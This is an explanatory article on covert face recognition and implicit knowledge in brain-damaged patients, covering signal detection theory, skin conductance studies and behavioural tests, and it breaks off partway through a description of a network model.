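# Covert knowledge in prosopagnosia, neglect and blindsight, and what it takes to attribute implicit knowledge to a person or a machine

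## What covert knowledge is and how it is tested

Covert knowledge, also called implicit knowledge, is information that affects how a person or other system responds even though the system does not report having it. For example, after a head injury in 1983, a patient known as FE could no longer recognise his wife and children by their faces. *Brain Potentials Reflect Residual Face Processing in a Case of Prosopagnosia* (Bobes, Lopera and colleagues, 2004) reports that when he was shown photographs of relatives and strangers, he rated every face "completely unfamiliar" but sweated more at the faces of his close relatives than at those of strangers.

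Some researchers take a result like this as evidence of knowledge without awareness, while others suspect that such patients are dimly aware of more than they say. Researchers now disagree in a similar way about language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose internal activity can contain an answer that their output lacks. Most of the experimental methods come from work on three disorders that follow brain damage.

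### The three disorders

FE has prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise people by their faces. It can be acquired through brain damage or developmental, meaning present from early life. Acquired cases generally involve damage where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, or further forward in the temporal lobe, according to Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*. Josephs and Josephs (2024), in *Prosopagnosia*, reviewed 336 patients at the Mayo Clinic. In those whose prosopagnosia was not caused by a degenerative disease, brain scans showed damage mainly in the right temporal and right occipital lobes.

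Many of these patients know that something is wrong. One man in the Mayo series shopped in other towns to avoid meeting people he might know. Another had failed to recognise his wife in a grocery store. They can no longer identify people by face, but they can still identify them by voice or name. In a 1998 test, FE identified 1 of 50 family photographs, but when the experimenters read out his relatives' names, he rated most of them as familiar or very familiar.

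People with spatial neglect fail to notice or respond to things on the side opposite a brain lesion, and loss of basic sensation or movement does not explain the failure. Neglect usually affects the left side because it more often follows damage to the right hemisphere. The review *Unilateral Spatial Neglect After Stroke* gives rates of 38% after right-hemisphere damage and 18% after left. According to Rees (2014), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, neglect is most common and lasts longest when the damage includes the right inferior parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Patients may eat only from the right side of the plate and bump into obstacles on their left. *Seeing without a Scene* includes a film of a man ten days after a stroke in his right parietal lobe. He does not turn when the examiner walks up quietly on his left. He answers to his name without looking round, and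 he does not react to a dollar bill on his left until the examiner moves it to his right.

Extinction is a related condition in which a patient notices a stimulus on one side when it appears alone, but misses it when another appears on the other side at the same time. For example, the patient will report a single picture on the left, but when pictures appear on both sides, typically reports only the one on the right.

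Blindsight is above-chance responding to stimuli in an area of the visual field that the patient reports as blind. It can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, which is the main entry point for signals from the eyes. Damage on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Clinicians map the blind area by flashing small lights and having the patient press a button on seeing one. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* reports that Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to demonstrate blindsight in people, with patients who insisted that they saw nothing in the blind area but pointed to the right place when told to guess where a stimulus was.

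*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes type I, in which the patient reports no awareness of the stimulus, from type II, in which the patient reports a feeling that something happened, as the much-studied patient GY sometimes did. To deal with this variation, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz added what he called commentary keys, which the patient pressed after each guess to indicate whether he had seen anything.

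### The experimental argument

Experiments on all three disorders rest on the same argument. The patient first fails a direct measure, which tests for the information itself with a question such as "who is this?" or "did you see anything?" The experimenter then tries an indirect measure or a forced choice. In an indirect measure, the experimenter infers the information from some other response, such as sweating, reaction time or preference. In a forced choice, the patient must pick one of the offered alternatives, guessing if necessary. If the patient succeeds at either, the experimenter infers that the patient has the information without being aware of it.

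Bobes and colleagues used both with FE. Electrodes on his fingers recorded the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, which Bauer had measured in the prosopagnosic patient LF twenty years earlier. On a scale where FE's largest response counts as 1, the faces of very familiar people produced an average response of 0.41 and strangers' faces 0.21. This difference calls for some caution, because it just missed statistical significance when the researchers included every face he had known before the injury, including those of a few family friends. It became significant only when they limited the analysis to people whose names FE rated as highly familiar. Among the familiar faces, however, his responses rose closely in line with how much each person meant to him, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

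In the forced-choice test, FE saw 14 pairs of photographs, each showing one close relative and one stranger. When asked to pick the person he could confidently recognise, he chose the relative in 8 pairs, about chance level. When asked instead which of the two might be an acquaintance, he chose the relative in 12. Twenty people who knew none of the faces scored at chance, so the relatives' photographs were not just more eye-catching. FE said afterwards that he had been guessing and that no face had felt familiar. The score of 12 is good evidence that he could tell relatives from strangers. The difference between 12 and 8 is much weaker evidence that the wording of the question mattered, because with so few pairs a difference that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

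Not every patient with prosopagnosia gives results like FE's. Some show no covert recognition (implicit knowledge of whose face is being shown) on any test, and others show it on one test but not another.

### Four claims

Discussions of these patients often fail to distinguish four claims that need different evidence: that the information is present in the patient's brain, that the brain uses it, that the patient knows it, and that the patient is aware of it.

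Presence is the easiest to establish. Rees describes a man with damage to the right inferior parietal lobe who pressed buttons to indicate whether he saw an object on the left, on the right or on both sides. When there were pictures on both sides, he usually reported only the right one. But if the picture he missed was a face, it still activated the fusiform face area, a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. Someone reading the scans could therefore tell that a face had been there. This does not show that anything the patient did depended on that activity.

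To show that a person uses information, the experimenter has to find a response that changes with it. FE's sweating and his choices between photographs are both responses of this kind.

Knowledge is harder to pin down, because it belongs to the person as a whole. A person's pupils narrow in bright light, but this alone doesn't show that the person knows how bright the room is. *Consciousness and Criterion* (Phillips, 2016) takes up a parallel distinction that the philosopher Tyler Burge draws for perception. On Burge's account, a visual system can register a stimulus without the individual perceiving it. Perception by the individual also requires a link to what the whole individual does, above all to the guidance of action. By that standard, FE's 12 correct choices are better evidence of knowledge than his sweating, because choosing, unlike sweating, is something he did.

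Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, uses a less demanding definition of knowledge, as information that a living thing can acquire, store and retrieve to secure its wellbeing. On this view, knowledge is unconscious when it is evident in a person's performance but he lacks metaknowledge, meaning that he cannot represent to himself that he has it. FE would then know which faces belong to his relatives. Readers who think that knowing something involves being able to rely on it, or to give it as a reason, will be less willing to say so.

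"Aware" has two meanings in this literature, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A patient's denial of seeing a stimulus is most directly evidence about access consciousness. Block has suggested that people with extinction may experience the stimuli they deny seeing, without knowing that they do.

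Implicit knowledge in the minimal sense is information that affects a patient's responses without being reported. To attribute it, researchers need only show that the information is present and used. They need a further argument to claim that the patient knows the information or is unaware of it, and the argument for unawareness usually rests on the patient having said "no".

### Signal detection theory

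Saying "no" is a decision, and people can reach it in different ways from the same evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, is the standard way to analyse such decisions. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a person on a very foggy street who hears a sound like footsteps, sees a vague outline and wonders whether someone is approaching. The theory represents the strength of all this evidence as a single number. The number varies from one occasion to the next because the fog, the footsteps and the activity of nerve cells vary. On average it is higher when someone is there, but it can be higher on one occasion when nobody is there than on another when somebody is.

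The observer therefore needs a cut-off, the response criterion, and says "yes" only when the evidence exceeds it. Saying "yes" to a real stimulus is a hit, and saying "yes" when there was none is a false alarm. A high criterion, which psychologists call conservative, produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms than a low one. The criterion shifts with the observer's expectations and with the consequences of missing a stimulus or reporting one that wasn't there. Someone expecting a friend on that street, for example, will accept weaker evidence than someone on a quiet road.

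Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the usual mathematics. In the equal-variance model, the evidence follows a bell curve on blank trials and another bell curve of the same width on stimulus trials. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the subject cannot tell stimuli from blanks at all. The criterion, c, is measured in the same units from the point midway between the curves, so that c = 0 favours neither answer and a positive c favours "no". Let Φ(x) stand for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then:

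- proportion of stimuli that get a "yes" (the hit rate) = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- proportion of blanks that get a "yes" (the false-alarm rate) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

In a two-alternative forced choice, the experimenter presents a stimulus and a blank, either together or one after the other, and the subject picks whichever gives the stronger evidence, without needing a criterion for "yes". The difference between the two pieces of evidence averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because the two vary independently. The subject is right whenever the stimulus gives the stronger evidence, which happens in a proportion Φ(d′/√2) of trials.

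A subject with d′ = 1.5 and a conservative criterion of c = 2 has a hit rate of Φ(0.75 − 2) = Φ(−1.25), or about 11%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−0.75 − 2) = Φ(−2.75), or about 0.3%. This subject denies seeing nearly nine stimuli in ten and almost never claims to see something that is not there. In a forced choice, the same subject is right in Φ(1.06) of trials, or about 86%. The table shows the effect of changing the criterion while sensitivity stays the same, assuming that the yes/no test contains as many blanks as stimuli.

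| Criterion (c) | "Yes" to stimuli | "Yes" to blanks | Correct in yes/no test | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 86% |
| 1 | 40% | 4% | 68% | 86% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.3% | 55% | 86% |

In the bottom row, the subject looks almost helpless on one test and competent on the other, although the subject receives equally good evidence in both.

Payoffs could lead someone to adopt so high a criterion. Phillips imagines paying a subject $1 for each correct "yes" and taking away $100 for each false one. If stimuli and blanks are equally common and d′ is 1.5, the criterion that earns the most is ln(100)/1.5, or about 3.1, and the subject should say "yes" to only 1 stimulus in 100. A criterion of 2 would be best if a false alarm cost about 20 times what a hit earned. Real subjects tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Few people would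 think Phillips's payoffs had stopped the subject from experiencing the stimuli.

For patients, who are not under threat of a fine, Phillips adapts another explanation from work on blindsight, in which the injury lowers sensitivity and the patient keeps the old criterion. Suppose that before the injury d′ was 5.5 and the person put the criterion midway, 2.75 standard deviations above the average blank. If the injury cuts d′ to 1.5, the midpoint drops to 0.75 above the average blank. An unchanged criterion is now 2 standard deviations too high, as it was for the subject in the worked example, and this can happen without the patient being cautious or dishonest.

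With real patients, the model's assumption that the two curves are equally wide is often doubtful. A yes/no test cannot check this assumption, so the experimenter has to collect graded confidence ratings. Sensitivity is also hard to measure in conservative subjects. Given 100 blanks, the subject in the example would make no false alarms about three times in four, and the formula for d′ breaks down when the false-alarm rate is zero. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. With 11 hits in 100 and no false alarms, it gives a d′ of about 1.4, close to the true 1.5, but this estimate depends heavily on the 0.5 added to the false alarms. Forced choice avoids this difficulty, although people can still favour one position or interval over the other.

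A difference in criterion may also not explain all of a patient's results. The model predicts how well a subject should do in forced choice from their d′ in the yes/no test, and experimenters can check this prediction. Derrien and colleagues cite work in which blindsight patients did better in forced choice than the model predicts, at least with stationary stimuli.

Signal detection theory has no term for experience. A subject with d′ = 1.5 and c = 2 might have a faint impression on most stimulus trials but consider it too weak to say "yes", or might have no impression at all while the evidence still influences the guess. In either case, the subject would deny about 89% of the stimuli and get about 86% of the forced choices right. A patient who denies seeing stimuli but guesses well about them may therefore be perceiving them unconsciously, or may have weak conscious perception that they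 do not report.

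## Skin conductance responses to faces a patient cannot recognise

A patient may deny knowing any of the faces because he demands a lot of evidence before he says "yes". If his skin responds more to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, that high criterion cannot have produced the difference, because sweating does not depend on it.

### Bauer's test of LF

The neuropsychologist Russell Bauer published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1984, in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*. He adapted the guilty knowledge test, a method of lie detection. Suppose a burglar has stolen a ring and the police have kept this detail secret. An examiner reads a suspect a list of five objects, one of them a ring, and records the skin conductance response to each. To an innocent person all five are equally plausible, so the ring will draw the largest response about one time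 in five. The burglar will tend to respond most to the ring, whatever he says.

Bauer's patient LF could not recognise familiar faces. Bauer showed him one such face at a time and, while the photograph stayed in view, read out five names, only one of which was correct. Bauer noted which name produced the largest skin conductance response, and he also asked LF to choose the right name. Later accounts usually report that the correct name produced the largest response for 61% of the faces, against the 20% expected by chance. LF's own choices were about as accurate as guesses.

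A score of 61% is unlikely to be luck. Even with only ten faces, and a one-in-five chance of being right on each, a score of six or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Excessive caution does not explain why LF chose names poorly either, because picking one name out of five requires no criterion for saying "yes".

Using five names also makes the result more specific than a difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces. The face stayed the same while the names changed, so a general sense of familiarity with the face could not have favoured one name over another. If the wrong names meant as much to LF as the right one, his response must have depended on whether the name matched the face.

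### Arousal without recognition, and recognition without arousal

Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio, at the University of Iowa, showed faces without names and compared responses to familiar and unfamiliar ones. In *Electrodermal Discrimination of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces*, Tranel, Fowles and Damasio (1985) first tried the procedure on college-aged volunteers without brain damage, who looked at slides of 8 famous people and 42 strangers. On average, responses to the famous faces were much larger. The procedure required only looking, so it was suitable even for patients who can no longer speak.

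Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, then reported on two patients with prosopagnosia who produced frequent, large skin responses to the faces of people they had once known, but not to strangers. In *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988), they recorded skin conductance in four patients, who also rated how familiar each face was. All four responded more often and more strongly to the familiar faces, but no patient's ratings distinguished these from unfamiliar ones. A rating scale lets a patient report a faint impression that he would not call recognition. However, a very cautious patient can still give every face the lowest rating, so these results rule out excessive caution less firmly than LF's choices did.

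Perhaps a skin response requires a weaker signal than recognition does. On this view, the brain produces a single signal of familiarity, and the injury leaves it strong enough to affect the skin but too weak for the patient to recognise anyone. Healthy people can show a similar pattern. Ellis, Young and Koenken (1993) found the viewing time below which each volunteer failed to recognise a face, then showed familiar and unfamiliar faces for less time than that. The familiar faces still produced larger skin responses.

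Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995), in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, described four people who recognised familiar faces normally but whose skin responses to those faces were no larger than to strangers' faces. All four had damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial frontal cortex, which lies on the lower and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. Some people with prosopagnosia show the opposite pattern, a skin response without recognition, and neuropsychologists call two opposite patterns like these a double dissociation. If sweating and recognition differed only in how much of the same signal they need, the four people would have shown skin responses to the faces they recognised. Tranel and colleagues concluded that the brain has separate, parallel systems for facts about a person and for the bodily feelings that go with that person.

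The four patients' results rule out the simplest single-signal explanation, but they don't show that the brain has two systems for recognising faces. Damage to this part of the frontal lobes also reduces skin responses to other emotionally arousing stimuli, according to work that Bobes and colleagues cite. The injury may therefore have left face recognition intact and disrupted only its effect on the skin response. A single memory for faces would produce the same double dissociation if some injuries mainly disrupted its effect on speech and others its effect on sweating.

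The patients in the 1995 study knew whose faces they were looking at but had no extra skin response to them, so a missing response is poor evidence that someone lacks the knowledge.

### Capgras delusion

People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know well. Fiacconi, Barkley and colleagues (2014), in *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, describe JH, a 79-year-old man with a form of dementia, who at times believed his wife of 28 years was a lookalike. Neither her wedding band nor a wedding photograph could persuade him otherwise. He once asked their son how the son could be sure that she was his mother.

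According to a long-standing proposal, Capgras delusion is the mirror image of prosopagnosia. The patient recognises his wife's face but lacks the feeling that normally comes with seeing her, and in trying to explain its absence he comes to think she is an impostor. Even when he was not deluded, the patient JH said that his wife never "feels the same". In a handful of case studies that support the proposal, Capgras patients had reduced skin conductance responses to the faces of famous people and of people they knew.

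A missing response cannot be the whole explanation, because the four patients with frontal damage also lacked it and still identified familiar people correctly. Some theorists therefore propose a second impairment, in the ability to evaluate and reject a strange idea. This would also help explain why JH ignored the wedding photograph.

Recognition is often impaired in Capgras delusion too. Fiacconi and colleagues found that JH, who had dementia and the delusion, did badly at recognising famous people from their faces and voices but not from their names. A man with the same kind of dementia but no delusion did not have these problems. In an earlier study that they review, two of four Capgras patients had trouble judging whether a face was famous. The delusion is therefore a less exact opposite of prosopagnosia than the proposal assumes.

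Arousal may even contribute to recognition. Fiacconi and colleagues describe an experiment in which healthy people took a memory test for faces and sometimes felt a faint vibration as a face appeared. The vibration made them more likely to judge that they had seen a new face before. If arousal can make a stranger seem familiar, a patient with prosopagnosia might also use his arousal as a clue, knowingly or not.

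### Patient FE

Bobes and colleagues made the fullest study of a single patient, FE, who recognised almost none of his family photographs and none of 8 celebrities. His injury had damaged the fusiform gyri, on the underside of both temporal lobes, including much of the fusiform face area. Yet he could still distinguish faces from non-faces, match faces, and judge their age and expression about as well as healthy people.

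Bobes and colleagues recorded FE's brain potentials, the small voltage changes at the scalp that follow a stimulus, as well as his skin conductance. They looked for a P300, a positive voltage that typically appears from about 300 milliseconds after something rare or important. FE saw 16 photographs of people from his family albums among 84 of strangers, each shown twice, and had to indicate which faces were familiar. He classed every face as unfamiliar. His wife, who knew the same people, recognised all of them and made only four mistakes with the strangers.

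The familiar faces nevertheless produced a P300 in both FE and his wife, peaking at about 520 milliseconds. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces became significant at about 425 milliseconds in FE and 485 in his wife, so his brain was no slower than hers to distinguish them. Nine younger adults who knew none of the people showed no such difference, so it is unlikely to have come from the photographs themselves.

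Bobes and colleagues found the effect in two sessions a year apart, and again in an experiment where FE only had to watch for upside-down faces. In all three recordings, the more familiar FE rated a person on hearing their name, the larger the P300 to that person's photograph tended to be, with correlations of 0.46, 0.52 and 0.52. These correlations are moderate, but finding the result three times makes it more convincing.

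In FE, the P300 to familiar faces was strongest towards the front of the head, whereas his wife's was strongest over the centre and back. Bobes and colleagues connect the frontal pattern with more automatic processing and suggest that FE's response came from a different route in the brain. FE noticed the upside-down faces without difficulty, and his P300 to them had the usual pattern, so his injury had not simply distorted the recordings. However, when five healthy people of about his age did the upside-down task with photographs of their own relatives, their P300 to those relatives was also mainly frontal, though weak and variable. They could presumably recognise their relatives, so a frontal P300 may depend more on whether a person is using the face's familiarity for the task than on whether the recognition is unconscious.

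While skin conductance was recorded from his fingers, FE looked at the faces of 13 people he had known and 39 strangers. He saw each face for two seconds, with more than 20 seconds between faces so that his skin could return to its resting level. The comparison that reached significance used 7 very familiar faces and 17 strangers. If each of the 7 is paired with each of the 17, the reported test statistic implies that the familiar face drew the larger response in 79% of the pairs.

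That is close to FE's own score when he had to pick the face that might belong to an acquaintance. Bobes and colleagues also asked him which person in each of the same 14 pairs seemed nicer and which was more trustworthy. The table gives his scores on all four questions, with the probability of doing at least as well by guessing.

| Question | Relative chosen, out of 14 | Probability by guessing |
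|---|---|---|
| Which person can you confidently recognise? | 8 | 40% |
| Which person seems nicer? | 9 | 21% |
| Which person is more trustworthy? | 10 | 9% |
| Which person could be an acquaintance? | 12 | 0.6% |

FE's score for trustworthiness, 10 out of 14, was not significantly above chance. Bobes and colleagues report that it was, giving a chi-square statistic of 4.86, but 10 out of 14 gives 2.57. The score therefore does not support their argument that feelings about people guided FE's choices. Only the score on the question about a possible acquaintance is hard to attribute to guessing, even allowing for FE's four attempts, and that question concerns familiarity.

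As far as the reported tests go, LF could not pick out the right name, even though his skin conductance response to it was different. FE's skin conductance differed between relatives and strangers, but he could also tell them apart himself when the question let him answer without claiming to recognise anyone. This makes it easier to suppose that FE had a weak impression of familiarity that he was unwilling to rely on, although he denied having any.

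### Identity, familiarity or liking

A skin conductance response varies only in size, so it cannot by itself identify one person among the hundreds that someone knows. Bauer could connect it with identity because he supplied the candidate names and looked for the one that produced the largest response. His result implies that LF's brain contained information linking a particular face with a particular name, and that this information affected LF's sweating.

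Comparing familiar faces with strangers' faces reveals less, because familiar people also usually matter more to the viewer. In Tranel, Fowles and Damasio's study of healthy volunteers, a second group rated the famous faces as more "significant" than the others. Fiacconi and colleagues reviewed other studies of healthy people, which found stronger bodily responses to loved ones than to other well-known people. So a larger response could mean that the viewer's brain has identified the person, or only that it has registered a face seen many times before, or one with pleasant or unpleasant associations.

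Familiar faces are also usually in the minority in such experiments, and rare items tend to attract more attention. This could exaggerate the difference in skin conductance but could not create it, because rarity can only have an effect if the brain already distinguishes familiar faces from unfamiliar ones.

FE's results suggest that feelings about a person affect the skin response to that person's face. Across 11 familiar faces, the size of his response had a correlation of 0.79 with how pleasant he found the person on hearing the name. But the people he felt neutral about and the people he rated as less familiar were all family friends. He both knew his relatives better and loved them more, so his responses could have reflected either familiarity or affection.

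Bate and Cook (2012), in *Covert Recognition relies on affective valence in developmental prosopagnosia*, tried to separate the effect of familiarity from that of emotional value. They studied WS, a 61-year-old man with developmental prosopagnosia, and ten people of about the same age who recognised faces normally. Everyone saw 15 famous faces mixed with 30 new ones. The comparison group responded more strongly to the famous faces, but WS did not. Bate and Cook then compared his response to each famous face with his rating of how he felt about that celebrity, which he had given from the name. The correlation was −0.61, and they concluded that WS was covertly processing the faces for their emotional value, without a signal of familiarity.

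One man's results are not enough to support that conclusion. The difference in the comparison group was modest. If individual differences follow a bell curve, the test statistic implies that about one healthy person in four would show no larger response to famous faces, so WS's failure to show one is unremarkable. The correlation is more interesting but imprecise. Bate and Cook give the number of observations as 34, which is hard to reconcile with 15 celebrities, and their significance level fits 14. With 14 observations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to −0.86.

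If a high rating meant that WS liked the celebrity, the minus sign means that he responded most to the ones he liked least, whereas FE responded most to the people he loved. Both findings would make sense if sweating reflects the strength of a feeling, whether good or bad, since FE's family albums presumably contained few people he disliked. If so, an experimenter could not tell from the skin recording alone whether a patient liked or disliked the person shown.

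The response is still informative about recognition. To respond differently to a photograph of a loved or disliked person, the brain must somehow connect the face with past experience of that person. But it might retain only the feeling, with no access to the name, the occupation or even the fact of having met. Such a patient would know less than the term "covert recognition" suggests. Bauer's result is the best evidence that some patients retain more, since a vague good or bad feeling about a face would rarely be enough to pick the right name from five.

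### One route or two

Bauer explained LF's results by proposing two routes from the visual cortex. A ventral route runs along the lower part of the brain into the temporal lobe and identifies the face. A dorsal route runs above it to the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion, and gives the face its emotional significance. On this account, a patient with prosopagnosia has a damaged ventral route but an intact dorsal one, so he responds emotionally to a face he cannot identify.

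However, the dorsal route would have to distinguish one face from another. LF's wife and a stranger of her age have the same features in nearly the same arrangement, so a route that bypassed the normal system for recognising faces would need its own detailed memory for faces. Schweinberger and Burton (2003), in *Covert recognition and the neural system for face processing*, reviewed the published cases and found that patients show covert recognition only if they can still encode faces to some degree. This would be surprising if sweating depended on a route that bypassed that encoding.

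Tranel and Damasio offered a different explanation in 1988. They suggested that their patients still had memories of what faces look like, and that the skin response showed a familiar face activating these memories. In their view, the injury had disrupted the links between these memories and everything else the patient knew about the person, and the result of the activation did not reach consciousness.

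Bobes and colleagues apply to FE a later model by Breen, Caine and Coltheart, in which a single memory for faces leads to two branches, one for knowledge of who the person is and the other for an emotional response. Prosopagnosia weakens the memory itself or its connection to the first branch, while damage to the emotional branch gives the opposite pattern, as in the 1995 patients. The model also connects the emotional branch back to knowledge of the person. Bobes and colleagues suggest that this connection gave FE the weak sense of familiarity behind his 12 correct choices.

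Other researchers think the face system is damaged but not disconnected, and still produces enough activity for sweating and other indirect signs but not for recognition. Computer models of damaged networks can behave this way. Pitcher and colleagues favour such an account because some patients briefly recognise faces when they see several together. Their patient, Herschel, did not recognise Paul McCartney in photographs shown one at a time, but identified him when the same photographs were then shown side by side. The same thing happened in a second session five weeks later. Several photographs together might provide enough activation in a weakened system, but they should not have helped if his memory for faces were intact and simply cut off from awareness.

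FE's brain potentials count against one version of this idea. If his problem were damage to the early visual processing of faces, his brain should have responded slowly to familiar faces, but it responded at least as fast as his wife's. This compares him with only one person, but he was also good at matching faces and judging expressions. His damage therefore seems to have had its main effect after the stage at which the brain works out what a face looks like.

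The evidence as a whole best fits a shared system for encoding faces whose later effects are partly separate. Schweinberger and Burton reach a similar position. They accept that covert and overt recognition use the same mechanism in the cases they discuss, but conclude that skin responses and behavioural signs of covert recognition depend on partly different mechanisms.

### Patients who show no covert recognition

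Many patients with prosopagnosia do not show the pattern that LF and FE did. Bobes and colleagues cite a patient studied by Etcoff, Freeman and Cave in 1991 whose skin responses did not distinguish familiar faces, and other patients who scored at chance in forced-choice tests. FE showed no covert recognition in a task that measured whether faces affected his processing of people's names. Results also vary in developmental prosopagnosia. Medical Xpress (2012) reported a study in which about half of the participants' brain potentials distinguished famous faces at 250 milliseconds but not at 600. The other half showed no difference even at 250 milliseconds. Brad Duchaine, a psychologist who worked on the study, suggested that face processing in this second group had already failed by then, and that they had a different type of prosopagnosia.

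Some of these negative results may be due to insensitive tests. Skin responses are variable, experimenters can use only a few dozen faces in a session, and even healthy people do not always respond more to famous faces. But if covert recognition requires some remaining ability to encode faces, as Schweinberger and Burton argue, patients with more severe damage to that ability should have no covert recognition.

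Studies of a patient known as PS show that the result can depend on the measure. Simon, Khateb and colleagues reported in 2011 that faces she had known before her injury increased activity in her fusiform gyrus, in a region that includes the fusiform face area, although she did not recognise them. The faces of celebrities who had become famous since the injury did not. In *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition* (December 2025), PS had to pick out the familiar face from a set of three. She did no better than chance, while people without prosopagnosia made almost no mistakes.

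The scans show that PS's brain still held information about some of the faces she used to know, but the 2025 test gives no evidence that she could use such information to choose. However, the test asked her for the familiar face, and FE also scored near chance when he had to pick a person he could confidently recognise. He scored best when he only had to say which face might belong to an acquaintance, and PS might do better with a question like that.

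## Behavioural signs of face recognition, and a damaged network that shows them

A patient who cannot pick out a familiar face on request may still respond differently to familiar faces when the task is about something else. Psychologists have found such differences in how fast patients learn names, match photographs and classify printed words. Some of these effects depend on the name or occupation of the person shown, so they can reveal more than a skin response does.

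Much of the evidence comes from PH, a man who could not recognise any faces after a closed head injury but still recognised people from their names. De Haan, Young and Newcombe published their main experiments with him in 1987, about four years after the injury.

### Three behavioural tests

In the learning test, the experimenter teaches the patient to pair famous faces with names, some correct and some incorrect. For example, the patient may have to learn the name "Harrison Ford" for Robert Redford's face. The patient only has to memorise the pairs, not judge whether they are correct. Farah, in *Visual Agnosia* (2004), reports that some patients learn the correct pairs in fewer trials than the incorrect ones. De Haan, Young and Newcombe found this advantage even when they used only faces that their patient had failed to identify beforehand.

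Faster learning of true pairs seems to depend on what the patient still knows about the people shown. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition*, discuss Emma, a woman whose temporal lobes were degenerating. She was gradually losing her knowledge of other people, whether she saw their faces, heard their voices or read their names. When Sperber and Spinnler first tested her, she learned true pairs faster although she recognised none of the faces. She lost this advantage as her disease progressed.

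In the matching test, two photographs appear together, and the patient decides as quickly as possible whether they show the same person. PH could do this by comparing the pictures, without remembering the person, yet he was faster when the face was familiar, as healthy people are. He had this advantage only when matching internal features, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, so well-known hairstyles cannot account for it.

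In the third test, PH read a printed name and decided whether it belonged to an actor or a politician. Sometimes a face appeared with the name, and he had to ignore it. Healthy people take longer when the face belongs to someone from the other occupation than when there is no face. PH did too, although he was very poor at sorting the faces themselves by occupation. De Haan, Young and Newcombe still found the effect when they matched the two groups of faces for physical appearance, so it was not simply because politicians tend to look different from actors.

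An unrecognised face can also speed up a response, an effect psychologists call priming. PH responded more quickly to a name if he had just seen the face of someone associated with the person named. Morrison, Bruce and Burton, in *Covert face recognition in neurologically intact participants*, found a related effect in healthy people. Participants decided whether a name was familiar more quickly after seeing that person's face than after seeing an unrelated celebrity's, even when the face appeared too briefly for them to recognise it.

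The name tests show that PH's brain still connected politicians' faces with politics. A politician's face could not otherwise have slowed his response to an actor's name. A vague sense that the face was familiar would not have been enough, because the actors' faces were just as familiar.

### When patients have to choose

Slower responses to a name would be less surprising if PH could also classify the faces but lacked the confidence to say so. A forced choice tests this, because he does not need to be confident to answer. Stone and Valentine collected his scores and report that he chose a familiar face over an unfamiliar one 51% of the time. When he had to pick the politician from a pair that also contained a television personality, he was right 55.6% of the time, and he scored 52% on a similar test with only ten faces. None of these scores differs reliably from 50%, so a high criterion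 for saying "yes" does not explain why PH failed to recognise faces.

Scores this close to chance could still reflect a slight ability. Stone and Valentine pooled results from ten patients with severe prosopagnosia, including PH, who had each tried to choose the familiar face from a pair. Nine scored above 50%, and the average was 55.5%. If none of the patients had any ability, an average that high would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Stone and Valentine used a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations above 50%, and a two-tailed test would give about 7%. The evidence for the ability is therefore weak. If the ability is real, it is also small, since 55.5% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2.

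Whether a patient shows signs of recognition can also depend on the question he is asked. Greve and Bauer (1990) showed a patient with prosopagnosia some unfamiliar faces, then paired each of them with a new one. He picked the face he had seen 53% of the time when asked which was familiar, but about 70% of the time when asked which he preferred. Healthy people also tend to prefer things they have met before, even without remembering them. So a patient guessing which face is familiar may do best by choosing the one he likes, but he has no reason to think of this unless someone asks him which he prefers.

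### An intact system cut off from awareness

The oldest explanation of covert recognition is that the brain still recognises the face but the result does not reach awareness. De Haan, Bauer and Greve (1992) presented this account as a diagram in which a face-processing module sends its results to a "conscious awareness system". They suggested that the injury has cut this connection in patients like PH. PH could still recognise names consciously because names reach the awareness system by another route.

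The account fits PH's results well in one respect. His responses on the indirect tests followed the same pattern as those of healthy people, as they should if his system for recognising faces were intact.

However, the information in that system affected the rest of PH's mind. He was aware of reading a name, deciding that it belonged to a politician and giving his answer, and an actor's face slowed him down. The results of face recognition must therefore have influenced the process that led to a conscious decision, although PH was not aware of them. To account for this, the diagram needs another connection, from the face module to the patient's knowledge about people. It then has a system for awareness that is separate from the systems that retrieve facts and make decisions. In PH's case, the main reason to believe in such a system is the dissociation it is supposed to explain.

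### Weakened links between a face and a person

Two computer models showed that the dissociation could arise without a separate system for awareness. *Understanding covert recognition* (Burton, Young and colleagues, 1991) used a network in which each unit stands for one thing. Every known face has a face recognition unit, which responds to any recognisable photograph of that face. This unit is linked to a person identity unit, which also receives input when the person's name appears. Identity units are linked to units for facts, such as "politician", that several people can share.

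Each unit has a level of activation, which it passes along its links in both directions. Units of the same kind inhibit one another, so the most active unit tends to suppress the others. In the model, a person is familiar when the activation of their identity unit rises above a fixed threshold. To simulate PH, Burton and colleagues weakened the links between the face units and the identity units and left everything else unchanged.

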